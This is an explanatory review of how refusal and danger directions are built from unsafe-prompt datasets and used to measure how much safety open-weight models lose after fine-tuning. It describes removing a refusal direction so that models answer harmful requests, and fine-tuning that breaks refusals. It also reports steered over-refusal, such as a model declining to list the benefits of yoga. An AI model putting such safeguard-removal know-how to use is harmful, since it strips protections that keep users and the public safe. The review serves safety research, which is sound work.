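# Refusal and danger directions built from unsafe-prompt datasets, and their use in measuring safety after fine-tuning

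## Background: refusal, activations and fine-tuning

A refusal direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states along which the model's tendency to refuse a request rises or falls. Researchers find one by comparing the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. A danger direction is the change in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) when the model is trained on unsafe examples. After fine-tuning, which means training a finished chat model further on new data, the model may start answering harmful requests that it used to refuse. Both directions can help show how far this has gone without relying on test questions alone.

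The measurements require access to a model's internal activations, so nearly all of the work uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models used are often small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

During pre-training, a language model learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This task does not reward refusing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compares model families at each stage of training, reports that pre-trained models almost never refuse, but do so reliably once developers have trained them to follow instructions.

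Much of that later training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example conversations containing the answers the model ought to give, and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

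where θ stands for the starting weights, sᵢ for the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the desired answer. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests for which aᵢ is a refusal. Nothing in the formula itself concerns safety. With mathematics problems as data, the procedure is ordinary customisation; with harmful requests and compliant answers, it yields the Δθ that serves as a danger direction.

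Developers usually follow SFT with preference training, which works from comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers and a separate reward model learns to score answers the way people ranked them. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its SFT version. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

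−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight. In safety training, y⁺ is typically a refusal or another safe answer, and y⁻ is a harmful one.

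A model can be safe without refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can. For instance, the model might give a partial answer that leaves out actionable details. A direction that tracks refusal captures less of the safety behaviour of a model trained this way.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

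Chat models of this kind are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens passing through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation at that layer and token position. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, counting only those entering each layer.

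Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic in two steps. With xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the activation of token i at the start of layer l,

x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(x₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to and including position i. The MLP, a small network, then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already at that position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. What a layer adds along a direction stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

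Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the first word of a request cannot reflect the rest of it. Chat models wrap each request in a template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi and colleagues measure activations at the markers that follow the request, where the model has processed all of it but has not yet started its answer.

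### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

A vector has a length and a direction. To keep only the direction of a vector v, one divides it by its length ‖v‖, which gives a unit vector v̂ = v/‖v‖. Two formulas then compare any other vector x with it:

projection of x on v = x·v̂ = (x·v) / ‖v‖

cosine similarity of x and v = (x·v) / (‖x‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product x·v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the direction were v = (3, 4), with length 5 and unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The activation x = (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and a length of about 2.24, so its cosine similarity with v is 2/2.24, or about 0.89. Doubling x to (4, 2) doubles the projection to 4 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.89. The activation (4, −3) is at a right angle to v, so its projection and cosine similarity are both zero.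 Negative values would mean that an activation pointed away from v.

If fine-tuning only made a model's activations longer, their projections on a refusal direction would grow, but their cosines with it would not change. How to interpret a cosine also depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than expected by chance, though it would be unremarkable in two dimensions.

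The same formulas work for all of a model's trained weights, written together as one long vector. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the starting weights from the weights at a given training step and project this difference, or drift, onto a danger direction.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Many of the experiments use a cheaper method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model in effect uses

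W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. The constant α is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged.

This is convenient for measuring drift because the drift of that matrix is (α/r)BA. Wang and colleagues use r = 8 and α = 16, so the drift is 2BA. LoRA also limits the change in each matrix to at most r independent directions, which affects how much safety a model loses.

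### Measuring safety from behaviour

The commonest yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the model, have a classifier or another language model judge each answer, and compute

ASR = (answers judged harmful) / (requests put to the model)

The term "attack success rate" (ASR) comes from research on attacks, but in fine-tuning studies the "attack" is often the plain request. ASR figures from different studies are rarely directly comparable, because the requests and the judges differ. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o mini, a general chat model, as judge, whereas Wang and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

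A reward-model safety score is a number rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Wang and colleagues average the output of a pre-trained reward model over all answers and call this the Safety Score, where higher means safer. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the model's output as a cost, where lower means safer. The two descriptions are consistent only if they reverse the sign somewhere, which their formula does not show. The score also has no natural zero or upper limit, so only changes in it mean much. Arditi and colleagues use "safety score" for a different measure, a label of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one.

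They pair that label with a refusal score, which records whether an answer contains a stock phrase of apology or inability. Phrase matching takes little compute, but it works poorly on fine-tuned models. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that it undercounts their refusals, by an amount that depends on the model's writing style, and uses a language model as judge instead. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's command of language, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent answers on which a judge's safety verdict is unreliable.

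A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 that a model should refuse (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026). The harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones, much as a question about killing a stuck computer process resembles one about violence, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) counts refusals of them as over-refusal. Lower ASR and lower over-refusal tend to trade off. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics and found that lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal.

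### Harmless data can weaken refusal

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models separately on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers, for a single pass through the data. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The increases were somewhat smaller after Dolly. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten their earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

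Guo and colleagues found the same effect in newer models, and with far less data. The table gives ASR in percent before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In two of the rows, they first gave the model extra safety training.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
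| The same, after 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| The same, after 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

The most dramatic figures need some care because full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples damaged more than the unmodified Llama model's refusals. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, where guessing would give 25%. The LoRA result is more informative because the same model still scored 65.3% on MMLU after 5,000 examples, yet gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the harmful requests.

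Differences in training settings explain part of the variation between studies. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven practical tasks and found that a tenfold higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, substantially worsened the loss of safety in most cases. It also tended to improve performance on the task, so ordinary users have a reason to choose it. The training data matters too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had a Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then fine-tuned it on those answers. The model lost much less safety than when it was fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers, which suggests that the novelty of the data is the main cause of the loss.

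Behavioural tests can establish all this, but their limits give researchers reason to look inside the model. Both of the specially trained Llama models in the table began with an ASR of zero, so their starting scores could not be used to predict that one would reach 85.7% and the other 59.6% after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. The scores are also noisy. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run with different random seeds, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A high ASR can also mean either that the model has lost its capacity to refuse or that it has merely stopped using it. Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to zero with ten safety examples after a 100-example run, which suggests that much of the capacity had survived.

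Studies that use directions to fill these gaps follow the same steps. Researchers choose a dataset of harmful prompts or unsafe examples and compute a direction from it, either by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, or by recording how unsafe training changes the weights. They check the direction by shifting the model's activations or weights along it and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. They then measure how far a fine-tuned model has drifted along the direction and compare that measurement with the model's ASR and over-refusal. This comparison is essential because a direction that passed the check in the original model may no longer control refusal after fine-tuning changes the weights.

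## The datasets of harmful and harmless prompts

Subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for the other captures everything that distinguishes the two sets, including differences other than harm. A refusal direction therefore depends on who wrote the harmful prompts, which harms they cover, and which harmless prompts the researchers compared them with. A danger direction depends on its source dataset in the same way, but that dataset must also contain harmful answers because the model has to learn to give them.

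Most studies still use the same few public datasets. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses two from 2023, AdvBench and Alpaca, to check that its direction controls refusal.

For some collections, the table gives only the portion a study used. Wang and colleagues took examples from BeaverTails, Aegis and PKU-SafeRLHF. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took prompts from UltraChat. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, built pools from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot.

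| Dataset | Lead maker, year | Size and contents | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Zou, 2023 | 520 short instructions, which a language model wrote from human examples | No categories; every entry counts as harmful |
| MaliciousInstruct | Huang, 2023 | 100 short instructions with malicious intent | Every entry counts as harmful |
| TDC 2023 | Mazeika, 2023 | Harmful requests for a competition, with a fixed held-out set | Every entry counts as harmful |
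| HarmBench | Mazeika, 2024 | 510 requests by human writers, 200 of them in the style of AdvBench | Seven harm categories |
| JailbreakBench | Chao, 2024 | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | Ten harm categories |
| BeaverTails | Ji, 2023 | Questions with answers; 3,000 unsafe examples used | Safety of the question and answer together |
| Aegis | Ghosh, 2024 | Requests with answers; 3,000 unsafe examples used | Safe or unsafe |
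| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ji, 2023 | Questions with pairs of answers; 10,000-example version used | Which answer is preferable |
| WildGuardMix | Han, 2024 | 485 harmful and 430 harmless requests used | Harmfulness of the request |
| SORRY-Bench | Xie, 2025 | 440 requests that a model should decline | 44 categories in four groups |
| CoCoNot | Brahman, 2024 | Pool of 6,526 requests that a model should not simply carry out | Five reasons for not complying |
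| XSTest | Röttger, 2023 | 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts | Whether the model should answer |
| Alpaca | Taori, 2023 | About 52,000 everyday instructions with answers | Nothing about safety |
| UltraChat | Ding, 2023 | Conversations between two language models, one playing the user; 300 prompts used | Nothing about safety |

### Where the harmful requests come from

A language model wrote most of the instructions in AdvBench. According to the appendix of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), 50 harmful instructions were written by hand, and the model was then shown five of them at a time and generated ten more in each round. The resulting dataset is repetitive. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts only 58 distinct behaviours in it, or about nine versions of each on average. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*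 (2026), one practitioner also remarks that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially, and another describes most BeaverTails sentences as reworkings of the same harmful action.

Repetition matters because a difference in means gives every prompt equal weight, so a request with nine versions counts nine times as much as a request with one. A dataset can therefore be narrower than its number of prompts suggests. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a refusal direction from 450 AdvBench prompts, most of the dataset, but by Mazeika and colleagues' count these cover at most 58 behaviours. Adding MaliciousInstruct does not change the style of the prompts much, since *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes MaliciousInstruct's instructions as similar to AdvBench.

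Mazeika and colleagues wrote the requests in HarmBench by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Some requests ask for copyrighted text, and others come with an image or a passage of background material. The remaining 200, which HarmBench calls "standard", most resemble the requests in AdvBench. The team also removed or altered requests that many people might make for a legitimate reason, such as questions that a biology student could ask. This makes the set more clearly harmful, but a direction built from it reflects flagrant cases and may be a poor guide to borderline requests, on which developers disagree.

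A prompt can be flagrantly worded without asking for especially dangerous content. One member of the HarmBench team searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of the older datasets, and found them for 50% of the AdvBench sample and 55% of the MaliciousInstruct sample. The test was small, but it suggests that much of what these prompts ask for is already public.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that many older datasets also contain requests that nobody could fulfil. A model may decline such a request because it lacks the ability, and the average would then include its activations as if it had refused for safety reasons.

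CoCoNot deliberately includes requests of this kind. Besides 2,596 requests that raise safety concerns, the pool has 1,500 that treat the model as a person, 1,092 that are incomplete, 1,049 that exceed the model's abilities and 289 that have no determinate answer. The safety requests make up only 40% of the pool, so a direction built from all of it would be closer to a direction for declining in general.

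SORRY-Bench contains only requests that a model should decline, with ten in each of 44 narrow categories. These categories fall into four broad groups of unequal size, with 190 requests on crimes and torts (civil wrongs), 150 on inappropriate topics, and 50 each on hate speech and unqualified professional advice. An average over the whole dataset therefore leans towards crime, and an average over one group leans towards that group's subject. Instead of using a single average, Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven categories across four datasets and found that the directions differed considerably.

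These categories also draw on particular companies' definitions of harm. HarmBench began with the policies of four companies, and JailbreakBench's ten categories follow OpenAI's alone. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that practitioners who reuse a dataset rarely challenge the definitions built into it. A refusal direction built from the dataset also reflects those definitions, even if the developer trained the model under a different policy.

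### Requests, answers and labels

Researchers can compute a refusal direction from requests alone, because they usually measure the activations before the model begins its answer. A danger direction requires complete answers, and AdvBench supplies only the opening words of a compliant answer to each instruction. Wang and colleagues therefore used the unsafe parts of BeaverTails and Aegis. They sampled 3,000 examples from each, so sample size cannot explain any difference between the two resulting directions. For their safety direction they used PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs of answers provide the comparisons that DPO requires.

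Each label in BeaverTails applies to a question and its answer together, so a harmful question can count as safe if the answer is a refusal, and an innocent question can count as unsafe if the answer gives dangerous advice. This labeling suits a danger direction because the unsafe label marks exchanges in which the answer does harm.

The same label is a trap for anyone building a refusal direction from the questions alone. The safe part of the dataset is not a set of harmless questions, and using it as the contrast set would put harmful requests on both sides of the subtraction. If a share p of the contrast set consisted of typical harmful requests, the difference in means would become

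μ(harmful) − [(1 − p) μ(harmless) + p μ(harmful)] = (1 − p) [μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)]

where μ stands for the average activation. With p = 0.3, the vector would point the same way but lose 30% of its length. Adding it to the model's activations would then have a weaker effect, although projections onto the unit vector would not change. In practice the damage could be worse. Harmful questions that drew a safe answer are probably not typical of harmful questions, in which case the direction would also tilt.

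WildGuardMix avoids this difficulty because it labels the request itself as harmful or harmless, so it can supply both sets of prompts for the subtraction. Joad and colleagues used only its non-adversarial test prompts, which leaves out elaborately disguised requests. The portions of SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot that the team used have no harmless prompts, so they paired both with the harmless requests from WildGuardMix. Because the resulting directions share the same harmless requests, any differences among them must come from the requests that the model should decline.

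A dataset labels each request by what a model should do, but a particular model may do something else. If the model answers some of the harmful requests, averaging over all of them mixes activations that precede refusal with activations that precede compliance. Joad and colleagues dealt with this by using only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. After filtering, each of their eleven categories had between 47 and 128 requests that the model should decline, and they typically sampled 32 of these to compute a direction.

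Filtering prompts by whether the model refuses them gives a cleaner refusal direction, but it complicates comparisons before and after fine-tuning. A model that has lost some of its safety training refuses fewer requests, so applying the filter again would select different prompts. Any change in the direction could then come from the prompts instead of the weights. Using the originally selected prompts both before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem.

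### What else separates the two sets

Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca. A random sample includes a grammar exercise, a sentence to rewrite, a speech for a public holiday and a question about sleep. Their sample of harmful prompts covers hacking, fraud, trespass and assault, and several are requests for a guide, a tutorial or step-by-step instructions. The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and the kind of text requested. They may also differ in length, because AdvBench instructions run from 32 to 156 characters and Alpaca prompts are not limited to that range.

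Chua and colleagues replaced Alpaca with UltraChat, which introduces another difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. AdvBench's prompts are blunt commands, while UltraChat's are messages from a conversation. The two sets' average activations would probably differ even if every request in both were harmless.

As a rough approximation, one can treat these influences as additive:

μ(harmful) − μ(harmless) = h + t + w + l

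Here h is the effect of harm on the average activation, and t, w and l are the effects of the differences in topic, wording and length. Taking more prompts from the same datasets reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, but t, w and l stay the same size because they are systematic. A direction can therefore be highly reproducible and still contain all three. When Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the same category, the directions had average cosine similarities above 0.95. This shows that 32 prompts are enough to estimate the difference between those two sets, but not that harm alone causes the difference.

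Suppose, for example, that activations had only two numbers, that harm raised the first by 3, and that alarming wording raised the second by 3. If every harmful prompt in the source dataset used alarming words and no harmless prompt did, the difference in means would be (3, 3). A harmful request in alarming words would have a projection of about 4.2 on this vector. A harmful request in calm words, (3, 0), and a harmless request in alarming words, (0, 3), would both have a projection of about 2.1, so no threshold on the projection could separate them.

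Real models separate harm from wording better than this in their behaviour. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied the two separately and found that a small model refused 59% of harmful requests in neutral language, against 12% of harmless requests in alarming language. Wording still affects refusal, partly through the activations that these directions describe. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) raised refusal in eight models by adding words to the end of a text. Shifting the activations back along each model's own direction then removed between 41% and 92% of the increase, while shifting them along random directions at right angles to it had almost no effect.

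The obvious remedy is a contrast set that matches the harmful prompts in everything except harm. JailbreakBench matches them closely on topic by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, it pairs a request for help with charity fraud with a question about known cases. Chao and colleagues wrote the harmless requests to detect models that refuse on keywords alone, and they concede that some are borderline. XSTest also contains harmless prompts with threatening vocabulary.

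Matching prompts by topic can, however, remove some of the signal that researchers want to isolate, because a harmless question about fraud may produce part of that signal and the subtraction would cancel it. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that, in one architecture, matched contrast sets gave a direction with less topic information than unmatched sets did, but that direction had little influence on refusal. The best contrast set may therefore depend on whether researchers want to use the direction to control a model or to measure it.

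The extra terms are a serious concern when measuring fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions can change how a model processes commands, how-to questions or Alpaca-style phrasing. If the direction contains any of these, projections onto it can change even when the model's tendency to refuse does not.

### Overlap between source and test prompts

Testing a direction on the prompts that produced it exaggerates how well it works. Suppose that the activation on harmful prompt i is xᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where μ is the typical harmful activation and εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that prompt. The average of n prompts contains εᵢ/n, and so does the difference in means, r. Projecting the same prompt onto r therefore adds roughly

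‖εᵢ‖² / (n‖r‖)

to the reading, whereas the corresponding term for an unrelated new prompt averages out to zero. If the peculiarities of a prompt are twice as long as r, the bonus equals 12.5% of the distance between the harmful and harmless averages when n = 32, and about 3% when n = 128. A close rewording of a source prompt shares many of its peculiarities and collects much of the same bonus.

Chua and colleagues and Zhong and Li build directions from AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues use it to test models after fine-tuning. Neither use is wrong in itself, and Zhong and Li run their safety tests on the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a separate collection. But if someone compared an AdvBench direction from one study with AdvBench attack success rates from another, any agreement between them might hold only for the requests in AdvBench.

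Arditi and colleagues took more precautions, including filtering their harmful sets so that no instruction appeared in more than one. They sampled 128 harmful training prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023, and used 32 standard requests from HarmBench's validation set to choose among candidate directions. Their harmless prompts, 128 for training and 32 for validation, all came from Alpaca. They tested on JailbreakBench and 159 standard requests from HarmBench's test set.

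That filter was necessary because the datasets share material. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from TDC 2023 and HarmBench. HarmBench's standard requests are themselves modeled on those in AdvBench and TDC 2023. Without filtering, a test on JailbreakBench could have included some of the instructions used to build the direction.

Removing identical instructions may not be enough, because a word-for-word comparison misses rewordings, and AdvBench has many. Mazeika and colleagues set a stricter rule for HarmBench that bars developers from tuning attacks and defences on the test requests or on requests with the same meaning. Leftover rewordings are unlikely to overturn a coarse finding, for example that adding a direction makes a model refuse. They could matter more when researchers use projections to rank fine-tuned models whose safety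 differs only slightly.

Arditi and colleagues also dropped harmful prompts from the validation and test sets if the model seemed likely to answer them, and harmless prompts if it seemed likely to refuse. They judged this from the probability that the first token of the answer would be one that typically begins a refusal. The filter gives a clear baseline for testing an intervention, but it removes requests that the original model might either answer or refuse, and fine-tuning might affect those first.

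Alpaca creates a similar conflict on the harmless side. Many refusal directions use its prompts as the contrast set, and it is also one of the most common datasets for benign fine-tuning. A researcher who used it for both would train the model on the kind of prompts that define the harmless end of the scale, perhaps on the same ones. This training could shift the model's activations on those prompts without changing how it handles harmful requests. Using a contrast set from a different dataset would avoid this.

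The model that judges safety can also share a source with the direction. Wang and colleagues compute their Safety Score with a reward model for which they cite the PKU-SafeRLHF paper, and they train their safety direction on an earlier version of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The score and the direction may therefore reflect the same view of what counts as a safe answer. Their attack success rates are a more independent check because they come from Meta's Llama Guard 3.

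## From prompts to a direction in activation space

Many refusal directions come from a procedure that Arditi and colleagues tried on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts, subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other to get many candidate vectors, and used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose one. Most of the evidence that the chosen vector is related to refusal comes from the steps after the subtraction.

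### Two averages and a subtraction

For each layer l and each template token i after the request, they computed

μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/128) Σ xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(t), summed over the harmful training prompts t

νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/128) Σ xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(t), summed over the harmless training prompts t

rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(t) is the activation that prompt t produces at that layer and token. The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and r̂ is the unit vector along r.

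Suppose each activation has two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference is r = (3, −1), which has a length of about 3.16. The projections onto r are about 2.53 and 4.43 for the harmful prompts, and about 0.63 and 0 for the harmless ones.

The −1 in r comes entirely from the harmless prompt at (1, 3). If that prompt had given (1, 1), r would have been (3, 0). With 128 prompts in each set, one unusual prompt changes r much less.

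The procedure yields one vector for every combination of layer and template token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so there are 160 candidate vectors.

### Choosing one vector

To compare candidates without generating thousands of answers, Arditi and colleagues used the same first-token shortcut as for filtering their prompts. They listed the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals and added up their probabilities. For Llama 3 the list contains only "I", as in "I cannot". If P is the total, the refusal metric is its log-odds:

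refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

A value of zero means even odds of a refusal opening. Each candidate then gets three scores on the validation prompts.

| Score | Prompts | Change to the activations | What the score measures | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 32 harmful | Remove the component along the candidate | Average refusal metric | Choose the lowest |
| Induce | 32 harmless | Add the candidate | Average refusal metric | Must exceed 0 |
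| KL | 32 harmless | Remove the component along the candidate | Average change in the model's first-token probabilities | Must be below 0.1 |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), compares two probability distributions p and q and is zero when they are identical. The KL rule discards vectors whose removal disturbs the model's answers to harmless prompts.

A fourth rule excludes the last fifth of the layers (l must be less than 0.8L, where L is the number of layers). A candidate direction close to the output might only raise the probability of the token "I". Removing it would lower the refusal metric by suppressing that token, regardless of how the model had processed the request.

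For Llama 3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12, at the first template token after the request. Its bypass score of −9.7 corresponds to a 0.006% probability that a response to a harmful prompt opens with a refusal. Its induce score of 7.7 corresponds to a 99.95% probability for harmless prompts. Directions for other models met the selection criteria by smaller margins. The induce score for Llama 3 70B was 0.126, or about 53%, and the direction for Qwen 72B came from layer 62 of 80, just within the layer limit.

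The selected vector came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier one in the other four. The selected layers ranged from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way through the model. A layer and token that work in one model may therefore not work in another.

### The causal check

Arditi and colleagues then tested each chosen vector on prompts they had not used to build or select it. In one test they removed the component along r̂ from the activations at every layer and token, leaving everything at a right angle to r̂ unchanged. In the example, this moves both the harmful average, (4, 1), and the harmless average, (1, 2), to (0.7, 2.1). The two averages always coincide after this operation because r is the difference between them.

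In the other test, they added r to the activations at every token, but only in the layer r came from. In the example, this moves the harmless average from (1, 2) to the harmful average, (4, 1).

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. With the component removed, they refused less and unsafe answers became common. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified as safe dropped from 97% to 15%. In a test on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, adding the vector made the models start refusing. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

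Two further results suggest that the removal was fairly specific. Llama 3 8B's prediction loss on a large collection of ordinary text rose only slightly, from 2.348 to 2.362. The model could still produce a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one, so the intervention had not simply blocked the words.

This is much better evidence than showing that a direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, because separation is easy in a space with so many dimensions. One can split 256 activations of 4,096 numbers each into any two groups, even at random, and some direction will separate them perfectly unless the points happen to lie in a special arrangement.

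Testing on new prompts rules out that kind of accident, but not a systematic difference between the datasets, such as a full stop at the end of every harmless prompt. A direction that tracked full stops would still classify new prompts from the same datasets, but removing it would probably not change refusal. The causal check shows that later layers use the component along the direction in producing the response.

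Some independent support comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to encourage a trait such as openness or flattery. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, computed a refusal direction for each of six models and compared it with steering vectors built for other purposes. These vectors tended to raise ASR when they pointed against the refusal direction and lower it when they pointed along it. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

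Those figures come from the test condition with the clearest effects, in which each harmful request came with a simple template, so they may overstate the relationship. But Li and colleagues also removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction, and this consistently reduced the vector's effect on ASR. That result is hard to explain if the direction only reflects the prompts used to build it.

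The check does not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. It may also carry other information that the model uses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that removing the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing comparable random directions left it at about 75%. Removing the refusal direction barely changed this accuracy in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Finding one effective direction also does not show that a model has only one, and some later work finds several.

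### Selecting a direction without reading outputs

Selecting a direction by the first token of the answer can miscount refusals. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out that an answer beginning "I can do that!" counts towards refusal if the list of refusal tokens contains "I", while one beginning "Here's why I cannot help" does not. They propose selecting the direction using only activations.

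They compute candidates in the same way as Arditi and colleagues, with 180 training prompts of each kind, at the last five template tokens. They then find the 10% of layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity, on the assumption that refusal is most visible there. For each candidate, they record four averages in those layers on 100 validation prompts of each kind:

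- a, from harmless prompts
- a₊, from harmless prompts with the candidate added
- b, from harmful prompts
- b₋, from harmful prompts with the component along the candidate removed

The best candidate is the one that maximises

cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

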